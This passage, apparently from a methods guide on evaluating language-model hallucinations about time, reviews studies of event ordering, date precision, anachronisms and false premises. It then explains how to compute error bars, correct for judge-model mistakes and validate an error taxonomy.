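Sun and colleagues also hid a single year in each passage and found that the models' average tau dropped to about 0. They conclude that models depend heavily on explicit dates, but a problem with the prompt or the scoring seems a more likely explanation for the drop. In a four-sentence passage, a model that sorted the three dated sentences correctly and placed the undated one at random would average a tau of at least 0.5. A result near 0 means that the models also misplaced the sentences that still had dates, which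 they had handled fairly well before.

Stories raise a further problem because they usually tell events in roughly the order they happened. For *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues (2026) wrote 360 passages in which most events have no date and must be placed relative to one another. Models had to choose the relation between each pair of events from 13 options, such as "before", "during" and "overlaps". Always answering "before" was right for 60.7% of pairs, so a score of 60% on this test would not be evidence that a model understands time.

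The best model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, scored 45.2% under the scoring rule that the researchers had fixed in advance, and GPT-6-Luna scored 35.0%. These scores were low mainly because of formatting errors. The models had to write their answers as a large grid, and the scoring program rejected any row with the wrong number of symbols. More than three quarters of DeepSeek's rejected rows had one symbol too many or too few. When the researchers used a second program that recovered the usable parts of these rows, DeepSeek's accuracy rose to about the level of always answering "before".

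DeepSeek was right on 75.3% of the pairs it answered in a readable form. Always answering "before" would have been right on 59.4% of the same pairs. These pairs came mostly from shorter passages, so the 75.3% probably overstates how well DeepSeek would do on the rest.

Models had particular trouble with flashbacks, where the passage mentions the later event first. Flashbacks made up about 24% of the pairs with a clear before-and-after relation. A tester can report separate scores for flashbacks and ordinary pairs, because a model that follows the order of the text will do well on the ordinary pairs but get almost all of the flashbacks wrong.

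## Testing dates, anachronisms and facts that hold for a limited time

Eric Drummond was secretary-general of the League of Nations from 1920 to 1933, and Joseph Avenol then held the post until 1940. A model can put the two men in the right order and still answer "Drummond" when a user asks who held the post in 1936. Knowing the order of events is not enough for questions that require a model to know when something ended, compare several periods, or notice an impossible assumption.

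Cossio groups outdated, anachronistic and misdated facts under the label "temporal disorientation". The example given is the claim that Haruki Murakami won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2016. Murakami had not won the prize in any year, so a different date would not have made the claim true. Separate tests avoid this kind of mixture:

| Failure | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or falsely precise date | the right year with an invented day | ask for the day, month and year |
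| Ignoring when a fact held | naming Drummond for 1936 | ask the same question about different years |
| Anachronism | George Washington joins a video call | ask whether it was possible |
| Accepting an impossible premise | explaining what Galileo taught Aristotle | ask for the dates, then ask the misleading question |
| Wrong period voice | a doctor in 1888 who writes like a modern textbook | compare the answer with real texts |

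### How precise is the date?

Wallat and colleagues also tested how precisely their six models from 2024 could date events. GPT-4 gave the right year for 77% of events but the right day for only 56%. Llama 3.1 8B gave the right year for 53% and the right day for 13%.

Two of the models, Qwen 2.5 and Jamba 1.5, did better on exact days than on months, even though an exact date includes the month. The models often did not follow the requested date format, so the program that matched their dates to the answer key may have caused some of this discrepancy.

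A tester should score each part of a date separately. If an event happened on 12 June 1920 and the model answers "3 March 1920", the year is right but the day and month are hallucinated. The answer "1920" contains no error. The size of an error also matters. Llama's worst date was more than 300 years off, and its wrong dates tended to be too recent.

### Change the year in the question

Wallat and colleagues report that Mistral-7B, a small model, correctly named Nawaz Sharif as prime minister of Pakistan in 1992 but gave the same answer for 1970, 1995 and 2010. Other people held the post in 1995 and 2010, and Pakistan had no prime minister in 1970.

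To test for this, the researchers changed the time reference in thousands of questions. The table shows their five changes applied to "Who was secretary-general of the League of Nations in 1925?", whose answer is Drummond. The last column gives the relative change in correct answers across the six models.

| Change | New question | What a good model should answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift the year | "...in 1936?" | Avenol | −44% to −70% |
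| Remove the year | "Who was secretary-general of the League of Nations?" | all the holders, or a request for the year | −40% to −49% |
| Use relative time | "...101 years ago?", asked in 2026 | Drummond, as before | −28% to −50% |
| Move the year | "In 1925, who was...?" | Drummond, as before | +1% to +5% |
| Reverse the question | "When was Eric Drummond secretary-general?" | 1920 to 1933 | −47% to −68% |

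These are relative changes, not percentage points. For example, GPT-4 correctly answered 31.4% of the original questions in the reversal test, but only 16.5% in both directions, a drop of 15 percentage points, or 47%.

Only switching to relative time and changing the year's position should leave the answer unchanged. The loss from relative time is therefore a failure, and poor arithmetic is an unlikely cause because all six models could work out which year was five years ago. The researchers calculated each relative date from the year the model gave as the current one. Putting today's date in the prompt is simpler.

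A model asked who was secretary-general of the League of Nations in 1925 might name Drummond only because his name often appears beside the League's. The question can be reversed by asking when Drummond held the post, and the dates the model gives should include 1925. The reversed question is harder, though, because it requires two dates instead of one name. Also asking "Was Drummond secretary-general in 1925?" would help distinguish inconsistency from difficulty recalling the dates.

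For removal, relative time and reversal, the score after the change counts only questions that a model got right in both forms, so it can't be higher than the original score. The results for moving the year compare total scores, which can rise or fall. Asking the original question twice would show how many correct answers a model loses without any change in wording.

The year-shift results need the most care. Wallat and colleagues compared the new answers with the answer for the original year, so a drop in score can mean that the model noticed the changed year. They found smaller drops for shifts of five years than for one or ten, and suggest that this is because some events repeat, such as four-yearly elections, but a five-year shift doesn't match a four-year cycle. For five of the six models, the scores for one-year and ten-year shifts are also identical, which may be a mistake in the published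 table.

A better version of the test has an answer key for every year. Half of the changes of year stay within one term of office (1925 to 1929), so the answer should stay the same. The other half cross into another term (1925 to 1936), so the answer should change. A model that ignores the year will fail only on the second half. The tester should leave out handover years such as 1933, which have two correct answers.

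Removing the year from a question helps check whether the question needs it. More than half of the models' correct answers stayed correct without the year, so many of the questions didn't need one. Some probably described an event that happened only once. If a model answers an item correctly without the year, that item can't show whether the model uses years.

The models did use the year to some extent. On a separate set of 1,000 questions, GPT-4 scored 27.8% without any date and 43.5% with the year at the front of each question.

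The changes can also expose an unreliable answer when the tester has no key. One model answered that the footballer Bernardo Corradi played for Fiorentina in 2006. Asked about "17 years ago", it named Inter Milan, and asked when Corradi had played for Fiorentina, it replied that he never had. Using such disagreements to predict whether Llama's original answers were right beat a constant guess by 14.9%. That makes them a warning sign, but a weak substitute for a key. (Corradi changed clubs in the summer of 2006, so the question doesn't have a single correct answer anyway.)

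### Could it have happened?

An anachronism places something in a period when it could not have existed or happened. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman tested whether GPT-4.1 could label statements such as "Abraham Lincoln travelled by railroad while president" as possible or not possible. A statement counts as possible if the president was in office during or after the first year the activity was possible.

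Inventions can take years to come into use, so the researchers defined a grey zone for each one, from its invention to its first recorded use in the White House. They planned to drop any president whose term overlapped that zone.

Accuracy exceeded 90% in every condition. With batches of 6 or 20 statements, it was at least 98%. The published figures for batches of 10 are lower, at 91% to 95%, but they are identical to results from a different test in the paper, so they are probably a copying mistake.

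The high scores partly reflect easy items. Dropping the grey zones removes close cases, and many of the remaining pairs are a century or more apart. Reporting accuracy by the size of the gap would show how well the model does on harder pairs.

The individual errors are more informative:

- GPT-4.1 answered that Zachary Taylor and Millard Fillmore could not have appeared in a photograph while president. The prompt's own examples stated that James K. Polk could have, and both men took office after Polk.
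- It answered that John Quincy Adams could have. Adams did sit for a photograph in 1843, but he had left office in 1829, so the model may have known about the picture and missed the words "while president".
- It answered that Ulysses S. Grant could not have used the White House telephone, and the answer key marked this wrong. But the paper itself dates the first White House telephone to 1879, two years after Grant left office, so the model was right. The grey-zone rule should have removed this item.

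The question also has to make clear what "possible" means. When the researchers asked whether historical figures could have exchanged letters with a president, GPT-4.1 first answered that Rutherford B. Hayes and Dwight D. Eisenhower couldn't have met, then noted that their lives overlapped from 1890 to 1893. The overlap makes a meeting chronologically possible, but it was unlikely because Hayes was a former president and Eisenhower was a toddler in Texas or Kansas.

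The second test therefore asked only whether a group of presidents were all alive at the same time. The answer is yes if the latest birth year in the group is no later than the earliest death year. Eisenhower was born in 1890 and Hayes died in 1893, so for those two the answer is yes. Adding Grant, who died in 1885, makes the answer no. The table gives accuracy for batches of six questions.

| Presidents in each group | Half of the groups overlap | All overlap | None overlap |
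|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.0% | 86.6% | 94.4% |
| 3 | 91.0% | 79.7% | 92.9% |
| 4 | 85.4% | 62.4% | 95.5% |

Accuracy fell with larger groups, but only because GPT-4.1 more often answered "no" for groups that did overlap. For groups of four, the model also recognised fewer of the overlaps when every group in the batch overlapped (62%) than in mixed batches (74%), so it may tend to avoid a long run of "yes" answers. Asking each question in a separate conversation would prevent this.

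Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman attribute the decline to difficulty with handling several timelines at once, not to missing knowledge. But their knowledge screen didn't cover years of birth and death, which this test depends on. If GPT-4.1 had a fixed 7% chance of making an error about each president, it would recognise about 86% of overlapping pairs, 80% of overlapping groups of three and 75% of overlapping groups of four. The observed results for pairs and groups of three are close to these figures, but GPT-4.1 recognised only 62% of the groups of four, so combining the lifetimes probably adds some difficulty. Including the birth and death years in a control item would test this directly.

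### A paired test for false premises

A model that correctly labels an anachronism when asked about it may still accept one that a question takes for granted. Aristotle lived from 384 to 322 BC and Galileo from AD 1564 to 1642. The paired test has two parts, each in its own conversation:

1. When did Aristotle live, and when did Galileo live?
2. How did Galileo's lessons shape Aristotle's thinking?

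Suppose a tester writes 100 such pairs about different people and gets these results:

| | Rejects the premise | Accepts the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Dates both people correctly | 60: uses its knowledge | 20: has the knowledge but doesn't use it |
| Gets a date wrong or doesn't know it | 6: rejects it for some other reason | 14: lacks the knowledge |

The model accepts 34 of the 100 false premises. The top right cell indicates unused knowledge, at a rate of 20 out of 80, or 25%. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction between errors that a model makes without the knowledge and errors that it makes despite having it.

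The evidence that the model has knowledge it didn't use is still indirect, because a model could know both sets of dates and fail to compare them. Kim and colleagues treat knowledge as accessible only if an equivalent wording of the question elicits the right answer, and a request for dates isn't equivalent to the question about lessons. A third question, "Could Galileo have taught Aristotle?", is closer to equivalent. If the model answers "no" to this and still describes the lessons, missing knowledge can't explain the error.

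Two studies found large differences depending on how a question was phrased. In *Whispers that Shake Foundations* (2024), Llama-2-13b answered all 4,004 direct questions correctly but only 24.3% of the matching questions with a false premise. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) gave the Italian model Minerva-7B falsehoods about 25 facts. It accepted 18 when the question assumed them, as in "how many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?" It accepted between one and four, depending on the wording, when the prompt asserted the same falsehoods and then asked for the truth.

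They also removed the part of the model's internal activity associated with the false name. This restored the right answer in 11 of 25 cases where the model had stated a falsehood but traces of the truth were detectable inside it. Removing a random part restored it in none of them. The sample is small and the model has only 7 billion parameters, but the result fits the view that the knowledge was present.

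The London question is also hard to score because a model could give London's population correctly and never mention France. The tester then has to decide whether leaving the mistake uncorrected counts as accepting it. The Galileo question is clearer because a model can't describe the lessons without accepting the premise. A model may also answer a different question, about Aristotle's influence on Galileo, without pointing out the mistake. The tester should record such answers separately.

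How strongly a request assumes a false claim also affects whether a model challenges it. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, wrote each of about 13,000 claims into five kinds of request, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with citations. With extended reasoning switched on, models available in December 2025 failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims on average, and 37% to 70% when the request was a demand. A tester could do the same with an anachronism by asking whether Galileo taught Aristotle, then asking how he did, and then demanding an essay on it.

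A test needs a true premise to match each false one, or a model can get a perfect score by objecting to everything. "How did Aristotle's writings shape Galileo's thinking?" is a good control because it uses the same two names with a true premise. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, found that methods that catch more false premises usually also reject more true ones. On one set of questions, Gemini 3 Flash with web search correctly judged 94% of the false premises but only 76% of the true ones.

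They also labelled 100 questions from real conversations and found a false premise in about 13. At Gemini's rates, checking 100 such questions would produce about 12 justified objections and 21 mistaken ones.

Newer models differ widely in how they treat bad premises. Arena, a site that compares models, reports that 88 model configurations clearly objected to nonsense questions between 2% and 91% of the time, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 objecting most often. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that models accepted such questions at least half the time before late 2025. These questions aren't about time, and the results don't show whether a model lacked the relevant knowledge or failed to use it, but they suggest that Llama-2's 24.3% is a poor guide to current models.

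### Writing as someone from the past

People also ask models to answer as a person from another period would. A true answer can then be wrong for that period. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests this for English-language contexts from 1831 to 1930, with 866 questions based on 187 texts, including diaries, textbooks, trial records and novels.

Each question comes with a description of its context. One question is how central the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, and the correct answer is the one that Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist historian, would have given in 1922. Basu held that Indians had introduced Western education before Macaulay wrote his famous minute. A passage from a British colonial report of 1882 credits Macaulay, so it is a wrong answer here even though it dates from roughly the same period.

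Some questions can't be answered with the knowledge of the period they specify. One asks for the main advantage of the ferrite rod antenna according to a 1924 radio handbook. The antenna did not exist until the 1940s, so the correct reply is "insufficient information". As in PRISM, the prompt includes this reply as an option.

For 520 of the questions, a judge model compares the answer with the historical one and passes the new answer if it is at least as good. The other 346, including all those that ask for a passage or a line of dialogue, have too many acceptable answers for a simple pass or fail. For these, the judge compares each answer with several real and imitation passages, and the results place it on a scale where a real passage scores 90 on average.

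The best models scored above 90 on filling gaps in period texts and on questions of knowledge and inference. GPT-5.6 scored highest on writing new passages, with 71.7, and GPT-6 Astra scored 71.4, but differences below about 11 points may be due to chance. Part of the gap between writing and the other tasks comes from the scale, on which even real passages score only 90.

The models were better at recognising a good answer than at writing one. Underwood and colleagues took passages that had scored below half marks and asked the model that wrote each one to choose between it and the real text. Reasoning models picked the real text 71% to 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The test covered only answers that the judge had found weak, so it doesn't show that models could recognise the flaws in their better attempts.

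The judge gave GPT-4o about 16 out of 100 for an answer that showed hindsight. The question asks what an American army engineer would have written in 1861 about two kinds of coastal gun, and GPT-4o wrote that both would remain in use "until rifled technology matures further". This treats the eventual success of rifled guns as settled, when it was still in doubt. Newer models instead overdo the period style, with too many "thees" and "thous" and exaggeratedly pious women.

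The researchers also gave GPT-5.4 the right questions with the wrong contexts. Its score for writing fell from 68.0 to 54.3, and its score for knowledge and inference from 93.1 to 85.9. The context affects the answers, but a model can get much of its score without the right one, just as many of the questions about particular years could still be answered with the year removed.

Training a model only on old text does not solve the problem. Talkie-1930, which was trained only on text from before 1930, scored 32.9 for writing and 22.6 for knowledge and inference. It is much smaller than the leading models, so its scores are weak evidence of what a larger model of the same kind could do.

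Most failures to imitate the style of a period are not hallucinations under the working definition, because a modern phrase in an imitation of writing from 1888 makes no false claim. But if the model presents the passage as a real quotation from 1888, that claim is a hallucination.

### Whose history the test covers

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Temporal Reasoning and Alignment Across Chinese Dynasties*, wrote 8,750 questions about Chinese history from around 2100 BC to 1912. In one, the model has to find the mistakes in a script that includes chilli and the poets Li Bai and Bai Juyi. Li Bai died ten years before Bai Juyi was born, and chilli did not reach China until the Ming dynasty, more than 500 years after both poets had died.

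The table compares Chinese and American models of roughly the same type. All of them date from 2024 or early 2025.

| Type of model | Chinese model | American model |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Qwen-max: 52.3% | GPT-4o: 48.1% |
| Small | InternLM2.5-7B: 45.8% | Llama 3.1 8B: 20.1% |
| Reasoning | DeepSeek-R1: 64.0% | o1-preview: 48.2% |

The Chinese model did better in each row, and among the small models it scored more than twice as high. But ChatGLM3-6B, another small Chinese model, scored only 22.5%, so a model's training data probably matters more than where its developer is based. A ranking based on European history might look quite different.

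The pattern of difficulty is similar to that in the American tests. Models did worse when the people or things in a question came from neighbouring dynasties, and when there were more of them to compare. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 51% when there were two to 26% when there were four or more.

All the questions are in Chinese, so the benchmark doesn't show whether Llama had learned less Chinese history or processed the Chinese text less well. A tester could check by translating the items into English and adding matching items on European history in both languages. If Llama improved greatly on Chinese history in English, language would be a large part of the problem. If it remained far behind on Chinese history in both languages but did well on European history in both, missing knowledge would be the more likely cause, and a knowledge screen on the dynasties and dates could confirm it.

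## Sample sizes, error bars and judge mistakes

A test might find that 30% of a model's claims are hallucinations, but another set of items would have given a slightly different figure. A 95% margin of error describes how much the figure is likely to vary by chance. For a rate p from n independent observations, it is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

For 450 hallucinations among 1,500 claims, the formula gives 2.3 percentage points. But it treats the claims as independent, and claims from the same conversation usually aren't.

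### Why claims from one conversation count for less

The claims in an answer tend to be about one subject, which the model may handle well or badly. A model that gives the wrong year for the founding of the League of Nations may also get the League's age and the date of its first meeting wrong. Turns in a conversation are also connected, because each reply becomes part of the input to the next. Fifteen claims from one conversation therefore provide less information than fifteen from separate conversations.

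The design effect measures this loss. For m claims per conversation, it is

1 + (m − 1) × r,

where r is the correlation between claims from the same conversation. It is 0 if errors do not cluster in particular conversations, and 1 if the claims in each conversation are either all right or all wrong. Dividing the number of claims by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

HALLUHARD, for example, samples five claims from each of three replies per conversation, so m = 15 and 100 conversations can produce 1,500 claims. If r is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 14 × 0.2 = 3.8, and the 1,500 claims give about the same precision as 395 independent ones. The margin of error is then 4.5 points, about twice what it would be if all 1,500 claims were independent.

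| Correlation r | Design effect | Effective sample | Margin on a 30% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,500 | 2.3 points |
| 0.05 | 1.7 | 882 | 3.0 points |
| 0.2 | 3.8 | 395 | 4.5 points |
| 0.5 | 8 | 188 | 6.6 points |
| 1 | 15 | 100 | 9.0 points |

Adding conversations lowers the margin of error much more than checking more claims in each one. With r at 0.2, checking 30 claims per conversation instead of 15 lowers the margin only from 4.5 to 4.3 points. Adding another 100 conversations instead takes the same effort and lowers it to 3.2.

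The value of 0.2 is an assumption, and real values vary widely. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured a correlation of about 0.74 between school maths problems made from the same template, but only about 0.04 between programming tasks from the same software project. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that accounting for the grouping of questions by passage made the error bars on a reading test three times as wide.

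The naive formula can fail badly when many problems come from the same template. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 maths problems, either from 100 templates or from only ten. The score's standard deviation was 2.7 points with 100 templates and 9.2 with ten. The naive 95% interval stayed almost the same width, so with ten templates it contained the true score only 51% of the time.

The problem is worse with smaller units, such as tokens. Korun (2026), in *From Prerequisites to Predictions*, found that treating every generated token as a separate observation overstated significance by a factor of 4 to 16.

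### Resample whole conversations

A bootstrap gives an error bar without requiring an estimate of r or equal numbers of claims per conversation. For a test with 100 conversations, the steps are:

1. Draw 100 conversations at random from the original 100, putting each one back after drawing it. Some will appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Keep all the claims in each conversation drawn, and calculate the hallucination rate.
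3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the rates. The remaining range is the 95% interval.

Resampling single claims instead would break up the conversations and bring back the naive error bar. In *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026), Schessl found that resampling whole recordings of counselling dialogues, rather than single utterances, widened the intervals of 24 correlations by a median factor of 1.7. On three other public sets of conversations, allowing for the grouping changed few conclusions or none, so the correction is sometimes small, but a tester has to calculate it to find out.

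The same rule applies to other kinds of group, such as shuffled versions of one event list or different wordings of one question. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions for this reason.

Resampling works poorly with few groups. In Qiu's tests, the 95% interval contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates and 53% with two software projects. With one project it never did, because every resample contained the same project. Qiu got much better results by estimating r from earlier data and widening the naive interval to match.

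Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual error bars are often far too narrow for samples of fewer than a few hundred items, even when the items are independent. For instance, GPT-4.1 ordered none of 20 twenty-event lists perfectly. The usual formula gives a margin of error of zero for this result, as if the true rate were certain to be 0%. The Wilson interval, a common alternative for small samples, runs from 0% to 16%.

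### Correct the rate for judge mistakes

Resampling does not correct for a judge model's mistakes. To do that, the tester needs to measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity on a sample that people have also labelled. Sensitivity is the share of real hallucinations that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of supported claims that it passes.

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.88. It flags 90% of the hallucinations and also, wrongly, 12% of the supported claims. The observed rate is therefore

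observed = true × sensitivity + (1 − true) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true rate gives

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a judge flags 90% of hallucinated claims and correctly passes 88% of supported ones. If it flags 30% of all claims, the corrected hallucination rate is (0.30 + 0.88 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.88 − 1) = 0.18 / 0.78, or about 23%. Out of 1,000 claims, about 231 are hallucinations. The judge flags about 208 of these and 92 of the 769 supported claims, for a total of 300.

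Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to judge models and add an interval that allows for uncertainty in the judge's measured error rates. They simulated tests in which the judge scored 1,000 answers and people labelled a separate sample of 200 to measure its error rates. Intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never contained the true rate, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

 

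Correcting for the judge's mistakes widens the margin of error. In the example with 100 conversations, the margin grows from 4.5 to 5.8 points even if the judge's error rates are known exactly. If those rates are estimated from 100 hallucinations and 100 supported claims labelled by people, it grows to about 8.7 points. Most of the added uncertainty comes from the specificity, because most claims are supported and a small error in that figure affects all of them.

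A bootstrap can combine the uncertainty from a limited sample with the uncertainty about the judge's error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses one for a judge that decides whether points from different peer reviews are similar. Each round resamples whole papers, draws new values for the judge's sensitivity and specificity based on 164 labelled pairs, and uses those values to correct for the judge's mistakes. For a conversation test, the tester would resample whole conversations instead of papers.

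### Validate the judge in every category

A judge may be stricter in one category than another, which can reverse their order. Here the judge's sensitivity is 0.90 in both categories, but its specificity differs:

| Category | Observed rate | Specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported citations | 30% | 0.88 | 23% |
| Wrong dates | 27% | 0.97 | 28% |

Correcting for the judge's mistakes moves citations from the worse category to the better one. Using the judge's error rates on citations to correct both categories would have kept the original order, so people need to check the judge separately in each category. The new order is still uncertain because, with 100 conversations and 200 labelled claims for each category, the margin of error on the difference between the corrected rates is about 11 points, more than twice the difference itself.

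A judge's error rates can also differ between models within a category. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with an answer key. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower than Qwen. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates wrongly widened the gap to 33 points.

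The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Fiedler recommends checking sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is the denominator of the correction formula. A perfect judge scores 1 and one that guesses at random scores 0. Mistral Large scored 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. At 0.09, an error of one percentage point in the observed rate grows to about 11 points after correction.

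Using separate judge error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval for the difference between the models then ran from −64 to +53 points. A method that relies more on the human labels when the judge is weak correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead. With a judge this poor, the tester should find a better one or have people score more of the answers.

### Compare models on the same items

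Some items are hard for every model, so giving two models the same items removes much of the chance variation from the comparison. Suppose two models take the same 500 independent items and fail 150 and 125, a difference of 5 percentage points. If each model had taken a different set of 500, the margin on the difference would be 5.5 points, too wide to rule out a tie.

When both models answer the same items, the tester can count how often only one of them failed. Suppose both failed the same 90 items, only the first model failed another 60, and only the second failed another 35. The margin of error on the difference between their failure rates is then 3.8 points, small enough to rule out a tie at the 95% level.

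Testing models on the same questions and averaging several answers to each can make smaller differences between the models detectable. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) estimated the smallest difference that would count as significant on a programming test with 164 questions: 11 points for models tested on separate questions, 8 for models tested on the same ones, and 2 to 4 when the tester also averaged repeated answers.

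The same calculation works for test items and their controls. In the earlier event-ordering example, the model failed only the test item in 12 of 70 pairs and only the control in 2, a difference of 14 points with a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 24. This is good evidence that printing the years helped, but it doesn't establish that the effect was as large as the 10 points the prediction required.

### How many items are enough

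Miller gives a general formula for the number of items needed to detect a chosen difference. For pairs of items scored as pass or fail, it becomes

n = 7.85 × (d − δ²) / δ²,

where δ is the difference to detect and d is the share of pairs in which only one of the two answers fails. The number 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. A pilot or an earlier test can supply an estimate of d. If d is 20%, as in the ordering example, the test needs this many pairs:

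| Difference to detect | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 150 |
| 5 points | 620 |
| 3 points | 1,740 |

With only 70 pairs, the ordering test had about an even chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points, so a null result would have been weak evidence against a difference of that size.

These figures are for usable, independent pairs. If the knowledge screen removes 30% of the pairs, the tester has to write about 215 to end up with 150. If the pairs come in groups, the tester also has to multiply the number by the design effect.

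### Testing many categories at once

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate will produce some false alarms if the tester repeats it often enough. Across 20 independent categories with no real differences, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Comparing every pair of six models in five categories takes 75 tests, because six models form 15 pairs.

Two standard corrections start by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference. The table shows both corrections applied to five made-up results.

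| Category | p-value | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event order | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Citations | 0.012 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| Dates | 0.020 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| Anachronisms | 0.045 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| Self-contradiction | 0.300 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Four results have p-values below 0.05 before correction. Holm's method works down the list and stops at the first p-value above its own limit, so it accepts two results. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. The Benjamini-Hochberg method accepts every result down to the last p-value within its own limit, which gives three results. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the accepted results, so it suits an exploratory search for categories worth testing again.

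Either method needs the full list of comparisons. The software library *evalci* (2026) runs every pairwise comparison before applying the correction, so users can't correct for only the few that looked interesting. Writing down a few predictions in advance keeps the limits from becoming too strict.

### Repeated runs and prompt wordings

The same model can answer the same item correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. The error bar for the fixed set only has to cover variation between runs, while the one for the population is wider because it also has to cover the choice of questions. Most category tests are about the population, since testers want to know how the model does on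 more than the 70 lists in the test.

Running each item several times reduces the variation from randomness in the model's answers, but not the variation from which items are in the test. In an example from Miller, the model's chance of answering an item correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across items. Compared with one answer per item, two reduce the variance of the score by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds. The tester should average the answers to each item before calculating the error bar, because four answers to each of 100 items are not 400 independent results.

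Repeated runs also show whether a model fails on the same items each time. A 20% failure rate could mean that the model always fails a fifth of the items, or that it fails every item a fifth of the time. Rerunning a failed question would rarely help in the first case but often would in the second.

Lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls randomness, is a poor way to get steadier results because it hides the model's uncertainty and can change its average score. For example, a model that answers an item correctly 60% of the time may answer it correctly every time at temperature zero, while one that answers correctly 40% of the time may always fail.

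Prompt wording and the choice of judge add variation that testing more items can't remove. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) measured both effects on a safety benchmark scored by three judges. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 44% of the variance in the score, and their disagreements over particular items accounted for another 17%. Prompt wording alone accounted for less than 0.5%. In Messing's safety and political examples, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small.

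Using three judges and three prompts halved the error on the safety benchmark, at nine times the cost of the original design. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repeats cost 120 times as much as the original and reduced the error by only another 5%. On a multiple-choice test scored with an answer key instead of a judge, most of the variance came from the questions, and four prompt wordings gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%. A small pilot can show which source of variance is largest in a particular category. Averaging several judges doesn't correct a mistake they all make, so the human check is still necessary.

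### What to report

NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI bodies, recommends reporting uncertainty, checking judges against people and recording the settings of each run. For a test of one category of hallucination, the report should state:

- the definition of the category, the prediction and the smallest difference that matters, all fixed before the test;
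- the number of conversations, items and claims, and how many items passed the knowledge screen;
- the number of correct, wrong, hedged, unanswered and unreadable responses, and the denominator of each rate;
- the model's version, provider and settings, the date of the test and the full prompts;
- the judge's version and prompt, its sensitivity and specificity in this category for each model, and the number of human labels behind them;
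- the rate before and after correction for judge mistakes;
- the 95% interval, the unit resampled and the sources of variation it covers;
- the number of runs and prompt wordings, with the results for each;
- every comparison made, including those that found nothing, and the correction for multiple comparisons.

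## Checking whether a taxonomy's predictions hold

A tester can measure the failure rate of a category precisely even if the category is useless. Suppose someone divides hallucinations by whether the first false word begins with a vowel or a consonant. Any two people would sort them the same way, and with enough items the error bars would be tiny, but the labels wouldn't help anyone explain or prevent an error. Four tests help to show whether a taxonomy is any better than this:

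- Annotators who work separately assign the same labels.
- The categories differ on a measure that nobody used to define them.
- A remedy that works on one category works less well on another.
- Predictions come true that researchers made in advance and that rival explanations would not make.

The vowel scheme passes only the test of agreement.

Even agreement needs a correction for chance. If two annotators each label 90% of errors "factual" and 10% "reasoning" without reading them, they will still agree on 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa makes the correction:

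kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

In this example it is 0. Perfect agreement gives 1.

A division between kinds of error can be tested by checking whether a remedy works better on one kind than the other. Telling the model to write the year beside each event before sorting should correct many event-ordering errors on lists that pass the knowledge screen, and few on lists where the model lacks a date. If the instruction helped equally with both, the division would be of little use for choosing a remedy.

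### Asking again in other words

Kim and colleagues' division of confident errors into semantic illusions and confabulations has faced more of these tests than most. Their re-elicitation rule starts with a question that the model answers wrongly in its original wording. The tester then repeats the question with up to 30 paraphrases, several instructions about how to answer, and five settings for randomness. None of these may add a hint. The label depends on all the answers together:

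- If any answer is right, the error is a semantic illusion.
- If none is right but at least one expresses uncertainty, the case counts as expressed uncertainty and not as hallucination.
- If every answer is confidently wrong, the error is a confabulation.

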